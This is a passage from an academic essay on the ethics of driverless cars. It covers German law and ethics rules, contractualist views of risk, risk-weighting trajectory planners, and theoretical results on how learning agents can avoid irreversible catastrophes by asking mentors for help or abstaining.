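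The claim about courts is accurate, but it mostly concerns excuses, which don't tell an engineer what the car should do. The engineer needs to know which act is right, and the commission describes German law on that point as a quite general rule that killing one person to save others is unlawful. An engineer could program a car never to steer towards someone who was not already in danger. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the commission, gives an example of a rule that settles a life-and-death choice in advance in an interview, TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. A car is on a narrow road between a cliff face and a sharp drop when a child appears ahead, too close for it to stop. Lütge says programmers may not decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car should brake as effectively as it can.

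The word "readily" also makes the third step weaker than it looks. Rule 8 recommends an independent public agency to study accidents and process the lessons systematically, which would have little point if judgements about past cases could never improve general rules. Lütge wants a neutral body to keep a catalogue of scenarios with accepted standards, and to test cars against it before they go on sale.

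The conclusion compares the program with a driver who can judge correctly, but a real driver may be too frightened to judge at all. The commission also says that nobody can program responses to dilemmas in a way that is "ethically unquestionable", but human decisions can be questioned too. If a car's makers write no rule for dilemmas, its ordinary rules or its training will still determine whom it hits, and nobody will have examined the result beforehand.

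Rule 8 is more convincing about circumstances that a machine cannot detect. A pedestrian may run into the road through carelessness, or because someone is chasing him. A court can later find out why and treat the two cases differently, but a car's cameras may record the same movement in both. A human driver usually couldn't tell either, so the advantage comes from judging afterwards rather than from having a human driver.

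The commission has a separate argument about who should decide. In its example, children are playing on a hillside road, and the driver can avoid them only by driving over a cliff. If a programmer has already chosen for him, someone else has decided whether he lives, even if the choice was correct. The commission thinks people would no longer be autonomous in matters of life and death. This is a serious complaint for the driver but not one the children can make, because they never had any control over what he did. The complaint is weaker for the passenger of a driverless taxi, who, like a bus passenger, has already left the driving to others.

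### The hijacked aircraft

The commission's refusal to trade lives against each other follows a ruling on hijacked aircraft, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006). Germany's Aviation Security Act of 2005, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an incident in Frankfurt in January 2003, allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances showed that someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop the attack. Only the defence minister or a deputy could give the order.

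The court declared this provision void for two reasons. First, the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in disaster relief. Second, killing the passengers and crew to save people on the ground would violate their right to life and their dignity, by treating them as mere objects in an operation to rescue others. The court held that this was true even if they were doomed anyway, because a person's dignity doesn't depend on how long she has left to live. The judges also rejected the idea that people who board an aircraft consent to being shot down, calling it an unrealistic fiction.

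Much of the judgment concerns missing facts. The pilots' association told the court that even in perfect weather, fighter pilots can learn little about what is happening inside another plane. The hijackers' aims would usually remain uncertain to the end. A minister who waited for certainty would therefore act too late, so any order given in time might kill people unnecessarily. A cabin crew organisation added that messages from the cabin reach the ground through several unreliable steps, while conditions on board can change within seconds. The Federal Constitutional Court (2006) found this convincing, partly because the order had to pass through many people and a plane can cross Germany quickly. In the Frankfurt incident, an armed man circled the banking district in a light aircraft and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. It took about half an hour to establish that he was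 confused and acting alone. He landed after the authorities met his demands.

It is unclear how much the ruling depends on this uncertainty. The court said a law permitting such killings was inconceivable "especially when such uncertainties exist", which suggests that the uncertainty strengthens the argument without being its basis. Its view of an aircraft carrying only attackers supports this reading. The minister might be unsure of their intentions too, but the court did not think shooting them down would violate their dignity. If the suspicion is false, they can easily show it by turning away or landing, so the court held them responsible for any remaining doubt, which passengers can do nothing to remove. By that reasoning, a driver who ignores a soldier's signals bears some responsibility for the soldier's uncertainty, but a driver whose brakes have failed does not.

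The judges decided only that parliament could not authorise such a shooting beforehand. They expressly left open how criminal law should treat someone who ordered or carried one out anyway, so a pilot who fired might escape punishment. This supports the contrast in rule 8 between judging beforehand and judging afterwards, since a state can refuse to approve an act in general and still be lenient to the person who did it.

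The arrangement works for aircraft because a person acts in the emergency and a court can judge that person later. In a driverless car, there may be no one able to act. If parliament sets no rule, the car still has to respond in some way, so its manufacturer makes the general decision instead.

### Victims nobody can name yet

Rule 9 forbids cars to choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against each other, and it forbids those who create traffic risks to sacrifice uninvolved people. Under the rule, however, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

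The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving explains this exception by noting that people write the program before anyone knows who the victims will be. It argues that a program that lowers every road user's risk "in equal measure" was in the interests even of those it later kills. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk in advance but may seriously harm a few people.

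The argument relies on the difference between identified and statistical victims. An identified victim is a particular person whom a decision will foreseeably kill. Statistical victims are people whose number someone can predict without knowing who they will be. A minister who orders an aircraft shot down could in principle obtain a passenger list. An engineer who adjusts a car's braking can at most predict that about 60 people will die next year instead of 80. In his interview with TUM, Lütge says this difference is why the aircraft ruling does not forbid programs that reduce casualties.

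Suppose a car's brakes fail with three people in its lane and one beside the lane, and the car can only go straight or swerve. If each of the four was equally likely to be in any of the positions, each had a 75% chance of dying under a program that goes straight and a 25% chance under one that swerves. The swerving program lowers everyone's risk by the same amount, so it meets the commission's condition. But the commission also says that nobody may sacrifice one person to save several, even in an emergency, so the same program seems both justifiable and forbidden. The commission could not agree on what to do when several people are already in immediate danger, and recommended further study.

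The commission's comparison with airbags may explain how it could hold both views. An airbag that inflates improperly and kills someone has done a wrong, in the commission's terms, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to prevent such deaths. A fleet's program might similarly be justified even though each death it causes remains a wrong to the victim. This explains what a company owes the family afterwards, but an engineer can't use it to decide whether the car with failed brakes should swerve.

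The vaccination argument is also hard to reconcile with the aircraft ruling. When parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, nobody knew who would be on a hijacked aircraft. The people who challenged the Act had standing because they flew often. Someone who took two flights a year and worked in a tall building might have been safer overall under the Act. If not knowing the victims were enough to justify a program, it should have helped to justify the Act too.

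The case for treating cars differently from aircraft must therefore rest largely on other differences. Shooting down an aircraft is a deliberate attack by the state that kills almost everyone on board, while most traffic programs only slightly change the chance of a collision. That is a good reason to treat ordinary driving differently, but a poor one for the swerving car, because swerving into the fourth person is almost certain to kill him.

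### When only the average improves

The commission's condition is demanding. For example, suppose a town has a million people who travel only in cars and a million who only walk. A new program for the town's driverless cars changes each group's yearly risk of death as follows.

| Group | Risk before | Risk after | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants | 6 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 60 | 30 |
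| Pedestrians | 2 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 20 | 30 |
| Everyone | 4 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 80 | 60 |

The program saves 20 lives a year, but nobody can truthfully tell the pedestrians that it benefits them, because ten more of them will die each year. The commission's words "in equal measure" could mean that every risk must fall by the same amount or in the same proportion. The program fails on either reading, because the pedestrians' risk rises.

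Other standards of fairness favour the program. It lowers the average risk, halves the worst-off group's risk, and leaves both groups equally safe. Pedestrians could reply that equality doesn't benefit them, since they were safer before. They could add that rule 9 protects people who don't create the danger, though the commission does not settle whether a pedestrian counts as uninvolved in traffic.

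In a real town, most people both ride and walk. Suppose someone spends a share f of her travelling time in a car and the rest on foot, and her risk is weighted accordingly. Her risk before the change was 6f + 2(1 − f), or 2 + 4f, in 100,000, and afterwards it is 3. She gains if f is more than a quarter. A commuter who drives to work and walks to lunch would benefit, but a child who walks everywhere would not. A government could therefore use the commission's reasoning to defend the policy to most residents, but it would need a different argument for the others.

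Whether pedestrians can reasonably reject the program depends largely on the alternatives. If the engineers could reduce the occupants' risk to 4 in 100,000 and leave the pedestrians' at 2, total deaths would also fall to 60 and nobody would be worse off. Pedestrians could then reasonably insist on that version. If no such version exists, rejecting the program would save ten pedestrians a year but result in 30 more occupant deaths.

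### Prospects or outcomes

Philosophers, especially contractualists, disagree about whether to judge policies that fix life-and-death choices in advance by each person's prospects beforehand or by what happens to people in the end. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. They compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them together, so they can't prefer a policy simply because it leads to 60 deaths instead of 80.

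Johann Frick defended the ex ante view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). On this view, the strength of a person's objection to a policy depends on both how likely it is to harm her and how bad the harm would be. In one of his cases, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a one in 1,000 chance of death. A parent might reasonably choose the second for her own child, and Frick thinks a government may choose it for all of them, although about 1,000 will die. If the second vaccine were instead certain to fail in 1,000 known children because of their genes, nobody could justify it to those children in this way.

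Sophia Reibetanz had argued the opposite in 1998. She held that if we know a policy will kill someone, that person has an objection based on the full loss of a life, even if we can't yet say who it is. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2013 that when we know enough to tell what we would decide with full information, we should decide that way. Anyone who knew which 1,000 children would die would hesitate to let them die to spare the others a limp, and it is hard to see why not knowing their names should remove that hesitation.

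On the ex post view, much of the driving people now accept seems impermissible. Suppose a fleet could save each of a million passengers ten minutes a day by adding one in a million to each passenger's yearly risk of death. Many people would accept that trade for themselves, but on average one more passenger will die each year, and nobody's ten minutes are worth as much as a life. If the objection of whoever dies counts in full, the faster service seems impermissible.

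Neither view requires the commission's condition that everyone must benefit. In the invented town, rejecting the program would deny each occupant a risk reduction of 3 in 100,000, while adopting it would raise each pedestrian's risk by 1 in 100,000. The occupant therefore has the stronger objection ex ante. Ex post, the people who die under either policy lose equally much, and many contractualists would break the tie by choosing the policy with fewer deaths. Siding with the pedestrians requires a further principle, such as that imposing a risk on one person is worse than failing to reduce another's.

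The ex ante view seems to permit too much in other cases. Suppose a state held a lottery and forced the few losers into fatal medical experiments whose results made everyone safer. Each citizen might have better prospects with the lottery than without it. Frick rules this out by requiring a separate justification for each step of a policy. The lottery fails this requirement because the person who carries out the experiment cannot justify it to someone who has already been picked.

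This requirement might, oddly, make a morally competent car harder to justify than a mere tool running the same program. If only the engineers decide, they finish deciding before anyone can identify a victim, and a program that improves everyone's prospects may meet the requirement. But if the car itself decides, in the morally relevant sense, it acts against a particular person its cameras have already identified, and that act needs its own justification. The same difficulty arises if a remote operator can see the person and has time to intervene.

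### Whether trolley cases help

The car with failed brakes is essentially a trolley case, and philosophers dispute what such cases can contribute. Besides their point about risk, Nyholm and Smids argued in 2016 that the bystander at a railway switch decides alone and considers only the few facts in the story, while engineers, companies, lawmakers and others decide together how a car will respond and can consider anything they think relevant.

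In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), Johannes Himmelreich recommends studying ordinary situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic, instead of trolley cases. Trolley cases must be rare, because they require a car that can no longer avoid a collision but can still steer accurately enough to control whom it hits. Himmelreich also regards the design of driverless cars as partly a political problem, since people who reasonably disagree about ethics have to share the roads.

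Keeling's 2020 paper answers several such objections. Even if a dilemma is very unlikely, a manufacturer still needs a defensible view of what the car should do in one. Others object that a learned system has no place for a rule taken from a trolley case. Keeling replies, roughly, that people must still decide which behaviour to aim for in training. Moral argument is also still useful when a fair political procedure is needed, because citizens need some view of what is right to take part.

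Trolley cases help isolate one consideration, such as whether the number of victims matters. They help much less with the invented town, where the extra risk to pedestrians might come entirely from cars driving a little closer to the pavement to keep away from lorries, without any car ever facing a dilemma. Someone could have a firm view about every trolley case and still not know how close to the pavement a car should drive.

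### A planner that spreads risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, try to program choices of this kind. Their planner, which they published in a journal in 2023, repeats four steps as the car drives:

1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each path imposes on each road user, including the car's occupants.
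2. It sorts the paths by validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is available only when no better kind of path exists.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best available class. The cost normally combines risk, comfort and progress towards the destination, but if no valid path exists, only risk counts.
4. It follows the path with the lowest cost for one time step and starts again.

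The limit in the second step works like a human driver's decision not to overtake a cyclist. If passing would be too dangerous and the car can stay behind, it stays behind, however much time passing would save. The limit can't be zero, because then the car would hardly ever move.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts where other road users will go and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The planner estimates harm on a scale from 0 to 1, using a formula fitted to American crash data on serious injuries. An important factor is how much each party's speed would suddenly change, which depends on the two masses. If a 1,600 kg car travelling at 40 km/h hits a stationary 80 kg pedestrian, the formula gives a change of about 38 km/h for the pedestrian and 2 km/h for the car. The planner also distinguishes protected road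 users, such as people in cars, from unprotected ones. It ignores age, sex and other personal traits, as rule 9 requires.

Besides the limit on acceptable risk, four principles determine the risk part of the cost:

risk cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × average difference in risk + w₃ × worst possible harm − w₁ × responsibility discount

The average represents the utilitarian aim of minimising total risk, and the differences represent equality. The worst possible harm follows the maximin idea by ignoring probability, but it is raised to a power so that unlikely disasters don't dominate every choice. The discount makes the planner give less weight, but never zero, to the risks of people who are responsible for the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules. Motor vehicles also carry a small responsibility because they are heavy.

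These principles can conflict. Suppose one path gives the car's passenger a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist 0.03, while another gives both 0.03. The possible harms are the same and nobody is responsible. With equal weights, the first path scores 0.04 (0.02 for the average risk plus 0.02 for the difference), and the second scores 0.03 (0.03 for the average plus zero). The formula selects the path with the lower score, which is the second, although it endangers the passenger more and helps nobody. Philosophers call this levelling down. With two road users, it happens whenever equality has more than half the weight of the average, so a programmer can prevent it by giving equality a lower weight.

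Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner, with its principles weighted equally, with a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner left the car about as safe as the selfish one did, while people outside it, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much lower risks. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than the car's occupants because a collision would hurt them more.

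The simulated accidents gave less clear support. For some people outside the car, the total harm was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, possibly because there were few accidents to compare. The other road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test. The objection in rule 8 applies most strongly to that principle, since the discount would apply to a man fleeing an attacker as well as to a careless one. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In February 2023, TUM (2023) announced plans to test the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

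Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A driverless car may detect that it has room to pull in after overtaking, but the driver it has just passed may have lost sight of it in her blind spot, which makes the manoeuvre much less predictable for her. Tolksdorf and colleagues' own planner estimates how uncertain each road user is about what the car will do, and includes that uncertainty in that person's risk.

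They tested this in 683 simulated scenarios. Compared with a car that used only its own view of the risk, a car that balanced its view with everyone else's faced 7.5% to 8.7% more risk itself and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. A car that considered only the others' view did worst overall, because it took so much risk on itself. But the researchers set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, and those road users again didn't react to the car. The figures therefore partly measure how much the car would surprise others, and are weaker evidence of how many collisions it would avoid.

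Under both planners, the people in the car may bear more risk so that others bear less, which is the reverse of what happens in the invented town. Passengers, unlike the cyclist they pass, at least choose to ride, and they could read about the program first.

With either planner, someone still has to decide how much each consideration matters. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a future social consensus, and suggest that countries or even individual users might choose differently. Letting individuals choose would be hard to defend, because a passenger who chose low weights for equality and average risk would be choosing for every pedestrian on the route. The planner does provide numbers that the public could see and dispute before anyone is hurt. Rule 8 is not a reason to reject this, so long as nobody claims that the numbers are beyond question.

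### What German law requires

Germany passed the first comprehensive national law on autonomous driving in July 2021. The law covers cars that can drive without a human driver within an approved area, as Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) explain in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*. A person called the technical supervisor must be able to switch off the car's autonomous driving and approve certain manoeuvres from a distance. If something goes wrong, the car must be able to stop in the safest place it can find and turn on its hazard lights.

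The car also needs an accident prevention system that follows three rules. It must aim to avoid and reduce harm. If it can't avoid all harm, it must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

The Act turns part of the commission's rule 9 into law but leaves out the ban on offsetting victims, leaving open whether a car may hit one person to avoid hitting three. Kriebitz and colleagues think parliament probably meant to follow the commission and the constitutional court, but they want a clear statement from public authorities instead of manufacturers. They also ask whether crossing the road illegally is a personal characteristic. If it is, the responsibility discount in the Munich planner may be unlawful. If it isn't, a car may give less protection to a pedestrian who crosses at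 a red light.

A government decree of June 2022 added that when a car can save its occupants only by endangering others, it must not rank the others' protection below that of its occupants. European Union rules of August 2022 contain a similar requirement for fully automated vehicles, and add that cars should take account of how vulnerable other road users are. Neither set of rules specifies how many people a car may endanger to save a larger number. Neither clearly forbids the program in the invented town, which reduces pedestrians' safety until it equals that of occupants.

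## Learning to decide where mistakes cannot be undone

A statute can require a driverless car to put human life first, but the car still has to pick the manoeuvre that does so on a wet road at dusk. People learn this kind of judgement mostly by practice. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compared becoming good to learning a craft. People become builders by building, and become brave or fair by doing brave and fair things, at first because a parent or teacher makes them. Through this process, which philosophers call habituation, the acts turn into habits and the learner comes to enjoy them.

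Good habits don't settle what to do in a particular situation. Aristotle thought people also need practical wisdom, the ability to see what to do and act on it. He remarked that young people can excel at geometry but lack practical wisdom, because it requires familiarity with particular cases, which takes years. A junior doctor may want to treat everyone in a waiting room fairly and know the triage rules by heart, but still not notice that the man who has stopped complaining is in danger.

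The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, described how such perception develops in *Mind over Machine* (1986). A novice driver changes gear at a fixed speed because an instructor told her to. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver chooses a goal, such as saving time, and feels responsible for the result. A proficient driver senses that she is entering a bend too fast and then decides what to do about it. An expert eases off the accelerator without having to decide. The brothers concluded that expertise is not fast rule-following, and used this to argue against the rule-based artificial intelligence of their day. Like McDowell's point about moral codes, the objection has less force against trained networks, but a network usually makes a great many mistakes while it learns.

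### When experience can be trusted

Aristotle noticed that practice produces bad builders as well as good ones, which is why builders need teachers. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and admired their intuition, while Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting intuitive errors. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists found that they mostly agreed on when practice makes intuition reliable. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

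One of Klein's cases illustrates the conditions. A fire lieutenant took his crew into a house to put out what looked like a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. He had seen enough ordinary kitchen fires to notice that this one was different, and he ordered everyone out without knowing why. The floor soon collapsed because the main fire was in the basement.

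Kahneman later contrasted anaesthetists, who usually see the effects of their actions within minutes, with radiologists, who often never hear whether a diagnosis was right. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments that give accurate feedback "kind" and those that mislead "wicked". His best-known example is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was famous for predicting typhoid in patients before they had symptoms. He made his predictions by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was probably infecting them, and each correct prediction made him more confident in his ability.

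People who make rare fatal choices tend to get little feedback, and what they get can mislead them. Suppose one severe headache in 500 comes from a bleed in the brain, and a doctor sees 200 patients with severe headaches a year. On average she sees a bleed every two and a half years. If she misses half of them, and hears about only a quarter of those she misses, she learns of one mistake every 20 years. Over the same period nearly 4,000 patients go home and recover, which seems to confirm that sending people home is safe. A soldier at a checkpoint gets equally lopsided feedback. He soon finds out whether a car he let pass carried a bomb, but if he shoots at a car from a distance and his unit moves on, he may never learn who was driving.

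### How professions prepare for the emergency they rarely see

Professions that face such choices try to make them easier to learn. Trainee surgeons operate beside someone who can take over. Hospitals hold meetings to review deaths and complications so that doctors can learn from each other's cases, though hindsight bias can distort the lesson. Pilots practise engine failures in simulators, where they can crash and start again.

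Maternity care offers unusually concrete evidence about this kind of training. In about 2% of births, the baby's head emerges but a shoulder gets stuck behind the mother's pubic bone. Staff have a few minutes before lack of oxygen harms the baby, and pulling too hard can damage the nerves in its arm. From 2000, Southmead Hospital in Bristol had all its midwives and obstetricians practise the emergency on a mannequin. Tim Draycott and colleagues compared four years before the training with four years after it in *Improving Neonatal Outcome Through Practical Shoulder Dystocia Training* (2008).

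| | 1996–1999, before training | 2001–2004, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Births with a stuck shoulder | 324 | 262 |
| Staff used the recommended position for the mother | 29% | 87% |
| Babies injured | 30 (9.3%) | 6 (2.3%) |

The emergency was equally common in both periods, so the staff were not simply seeing fewer hard cases. But this was one hospital, and other things may have changed there between the 1990s and the 2000s. In 2020, Erik Lenguerrand and colleagues published a randomised trial of related training in 12 Scottish maternity units, with less clear results. After adjustment for a trend over time, fewer babies were in poor condition at birth, but the difference could have been due to chance. The case for rehearsal therefore seems good where there is a definite technique to learn that staff weren't already using, and less certain elsewhere.

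Near-miss reporting lets people learn from mistakes that could have killed someone but didn't. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood how low their clearance let them fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. In 1976 the US aviation regulator and NASA opened a confidential system through which any crew can report such an event, usually without a penalty if the error was unintentional.

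People therefore avoid pure trial and error where they can, but some remains because every surgeon has a first unsupervised operation, and the patient bears the risk.

### A small chance of ruin, many times over

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. It has to explore because it can't learn how much reward an action brings without trying it or something similar. If each exploratory attempt carries a 1% chance of ruin, the chance of avoiding ruin is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) over 100 attempts and below 1% over 500. To keep the total chance of ruin under 1% over a million decisions, the average risk per decision must be no more than about one in 100 million.

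The standard way to prove that such a program works is to bound its regret, the gap between the reward it collected and the reward the best available policy would have collected. Most proofs show that the average regret per decision shrinks to zero. That guarantee is sensible for a program that recommends films, but a surgical robot that killed one patient in its first thousand operations and never erred again would also meet it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most learning algorithms with such guarantees essentially try every behaviour to see what works. The proofs depend on assuming that no single mistake does too much harm, that the program can always get back to where it was, or that someone resets it after each attempt.

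Without some such assumption, nobody can guarantee anything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner must choose between two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes them beforehand, so even the cleverest learner can only guess.

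### Curiosity and the cat

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even a weaker guarantee, asymptotic optimality, is dangerous. A learner is "asymptotically optimal" if, in the long run, it does as well as anything could from the position it has reached. This allows for disasters along the way. A robot at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal once it gets as much reward as anything could from there.

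Their theorem concerns learners that are asymptotically optimal in every world a computer could simulate, and it assumes that no course of action in the real world leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under these conditions, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning roughly that the learner eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about. The event could be the death of a pedestrian or the learner's own destruction. In the second case, the learner ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it cannot destroy itself, which would be a serious loss of ability for a capable machine in the real world.

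In the proof, no amount of evidence can rule out a large reward from trying something again. Suppose the learner gives something up for good after 50 attempts. Everything it has observed is consistent with a world in which the 51st attempt would bring maximal reward forever. A learner that must do well in every possible world therefore has to try again, and the same argument applies after the 51st attempt. If each attempt carries at least some fixed chance of disaster, however small, endless attempts make the disaster certain. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never found out because he never tested it.

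The theorem concerns a guarantee over infinite time and every computable world, which no engineer has to give. An idealised learner that weighs each experiment's likely benefit against its risk may at some point stop experimenting, and Cohen and colleagues regard this as reasonable. The theorem shows that designers who require eventual perfection are requiring recklessness and need a different goal, but it doesn't predict that any particular machine will kill someone.

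Cohen and colleagues suggest that a program aim to match a mentor's performance. Their program, Mentee, hands control to a mentor more often when the expected information gain from watching is higher. They tested it on a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20% chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps and scored higher than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal programs, which explored until they fell into traps. However, they gave the mentor the trap locations, and finding those is the hardest part of the problem. Mentee can still fall into a trap when it acts on its own estimates, because only its exploration is safe.

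### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, try to cover those other steps too. Their learner assigns a probability to each of a large collection of world-models, which are complete hypotheses about how the world responds to actions. It selects the most probable models, adding them until their combined probability exceeds a set threshold, say 95%. It then works out how badly each plan could do under any of the selected models, and chooses the plan whose worst case is best. This resembles the minimax rule followed by Harry, the doctor with no probabilities, except that it ignores the least probable models.

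The learner hands a decision to a mentor if the mentor would do considerably better under a randomly drawn guess about the world, or if every option looks worthless in the worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that the learner eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of consulting the mentor falls to zero.

Their safety theorem says that a sufficiently pessimistic learner will probably never be the first to cause an event of a given kind, even if nobody told it that the event was bad. Take the event "the robot cuts the main artery". Among the learner's models is a twin of the real world, identical except that all reward stops forever once the artery is cut. While nobody has cut an artery, no observation can tell the twin from the real world, so the twin stays credible. If the group of models is large enough to include it, then cutting the artery is worth nothing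 in the worst case, and the learner does something else or calls the mentor. With β for the share of probability that the group must exceed, and w for the probability the learner gives the twin at the start:

P(the learner never causes the event first) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w

The formula also shows how pessimistic the learner must be. If the twin starts with a probability of one in a million, a learner with β at 95% gets no guarantee, because the bound on its chance of failure is 0.05 divided by one millionth, or 50,000, and any bound above 1 is meaningless. To bring the bound below 1%, β has to be above 99.999999%. A long period in which the mentor makes every decision would help by raising the probability of the real world and its twins together.

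The theorem assumes that the real world is among the models and that a mentor will not cause the event. Its guarantee also covers an event only as long as it has never happened, so if the mentor once cuts the artery, the guarantee for that event is gone. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the full method can be run only with very simple sets of models, and they offer it as an ideal for practical designs to approximate.

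### Asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell require less of the learner, which doesn't need a model of the world but must recognise when a case resembles one on which it has already had advice. At each decision it can act or ask a mentor. Its score for a decision is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of these scores is the probability of avoiding catastrophe across all the decisions, and regret is the mentor's probability of doing so minus the learner's. The aim is for regret to shrink to zero as the number of decisions grows, while the learner asks about an ever smaller share of them.

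Their key assumption, local generalisation, is that advice carries over to similar cases. If the mentor recommends an action in one case, taking it in another increases the risk by at most L times the distance between the cases, where L is a fixed number. The 2025 paper gives the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably mean much the same. If L were 2% per millimetre, using the advice for one spot on the other would add at most 0.2% to the risk.

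Even this is not enough in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks the mentor about a shrinking share of decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided one. Suppose a million decisions are spread evenly over 10,000 types of case. Each type has two possible actions, one of them right, and knowing the right action for one type doesn't help with the others. With L at 1 and cases measured on a scale from 0 to 1, a wrong action carries only a 0.0025% risk of catastrophe on average. But if the learner has asked about hardly any of the types, it will choose the wrong action about half a million times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly four in a million.

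The positive result also assumes a limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The learner keeps a set of candidate policies and favours those that have agreed with the mentor. It asks the mentor at random now and then, and also whenever the proposed action is one the mentor has never recommended in a sufficiently similar case. Favouring policies that have agreed with the mentor keeps mistakes rare, while asking about unfamiliar actions limits the harm each mistake can do. Together, they make both the total extra risk and the share of cases in which the learner asks approach zero.

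How fast they fall depends heavily on n, the number of features needed to describe a case. If T is the number of decisions, the bound on extra risk shrinks like T to the power −1/(2n + 1), and the bound on the share of questions like T to the power −1/(4n + 2). For a million decisions, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Features needed to describe a case | Extra risk | Share of decisions referred to the mentor |
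|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 14% | 37% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |

These are upper bounds, so a real system might do much better. But describing a street at night takes far more than ten features, and with that many, the theorem guarantees very little within any realistic number of trips.

The 2025 paper extends the result to settings where an action changes what the learner faces next and nobody resets the learner. It compares the learner with a mentor who started in the same place, so a robot that falls into a pit has failed, even if it then acts as well as anyone could from there. Plaut and colleagues think this may be the first formal proof that a learner can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded environment where errors can be permanent.

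The guarantees are relative to the mentor's own record, and in the 2024 paper the researchers suggest that if no almost always safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better to avoid the application. A mentor must also answer in time. A triage program can wait for a nurse, but the car on the night road may have half a second. The mentor can also be wrong. When a Waymo car in Austin stopped and prompted a person to say whether it was behind an active school bus, the person answered incorrectly.

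### When nobody can answer

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers a learner that has no mentor but can choose to do nothing. The learner already has a policy that works in familiar cases. At each step it either follows that policy, risking an unlimited loss, or abstains and gets a reward of zero. The worst possible loss grows at a bounded rate as cases get further from the familiar ones, so the learner can tell how bad a mistake might be before making it.

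They show that some caution is necessary. When very strange cases are common enough, a learner that always acts the first time, without checking how strange the case is, can have an infinite expected loss. But if every case is far from anything familiar, no method, however cautious, can guarantee that average regret will shrink, because the learner can't discover whether acting is good without risking disaster, and it learns nothing by abstaining. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar cases, and abstains wherever the evidence shows that acting is harmful. If the cases all come from one fixed source, its average regret falls to zero.

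Liaw and Plaut assume that doing nothing is always safe. A surgical robot can decline to make the first incision, but it can't safely stop halfway through the operation. Doing nothing may also kill when a car is in the fast lane or a patient is bleeding.

### Practice worlds and borrowed judgement

Most engineers avoid the problem by training the machine in a simulator, where a car can hit pedestrians without hurting anyone. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, applies this approach to moral training. A simulated robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge may fall into the water and drown unless the robot rescues them. At first it ignores them. A "moral judge" then tells the robot that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds a rule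 that it has a duty to help when someone is in the water. Further corrections can teach it which duty comes first when two conflict.

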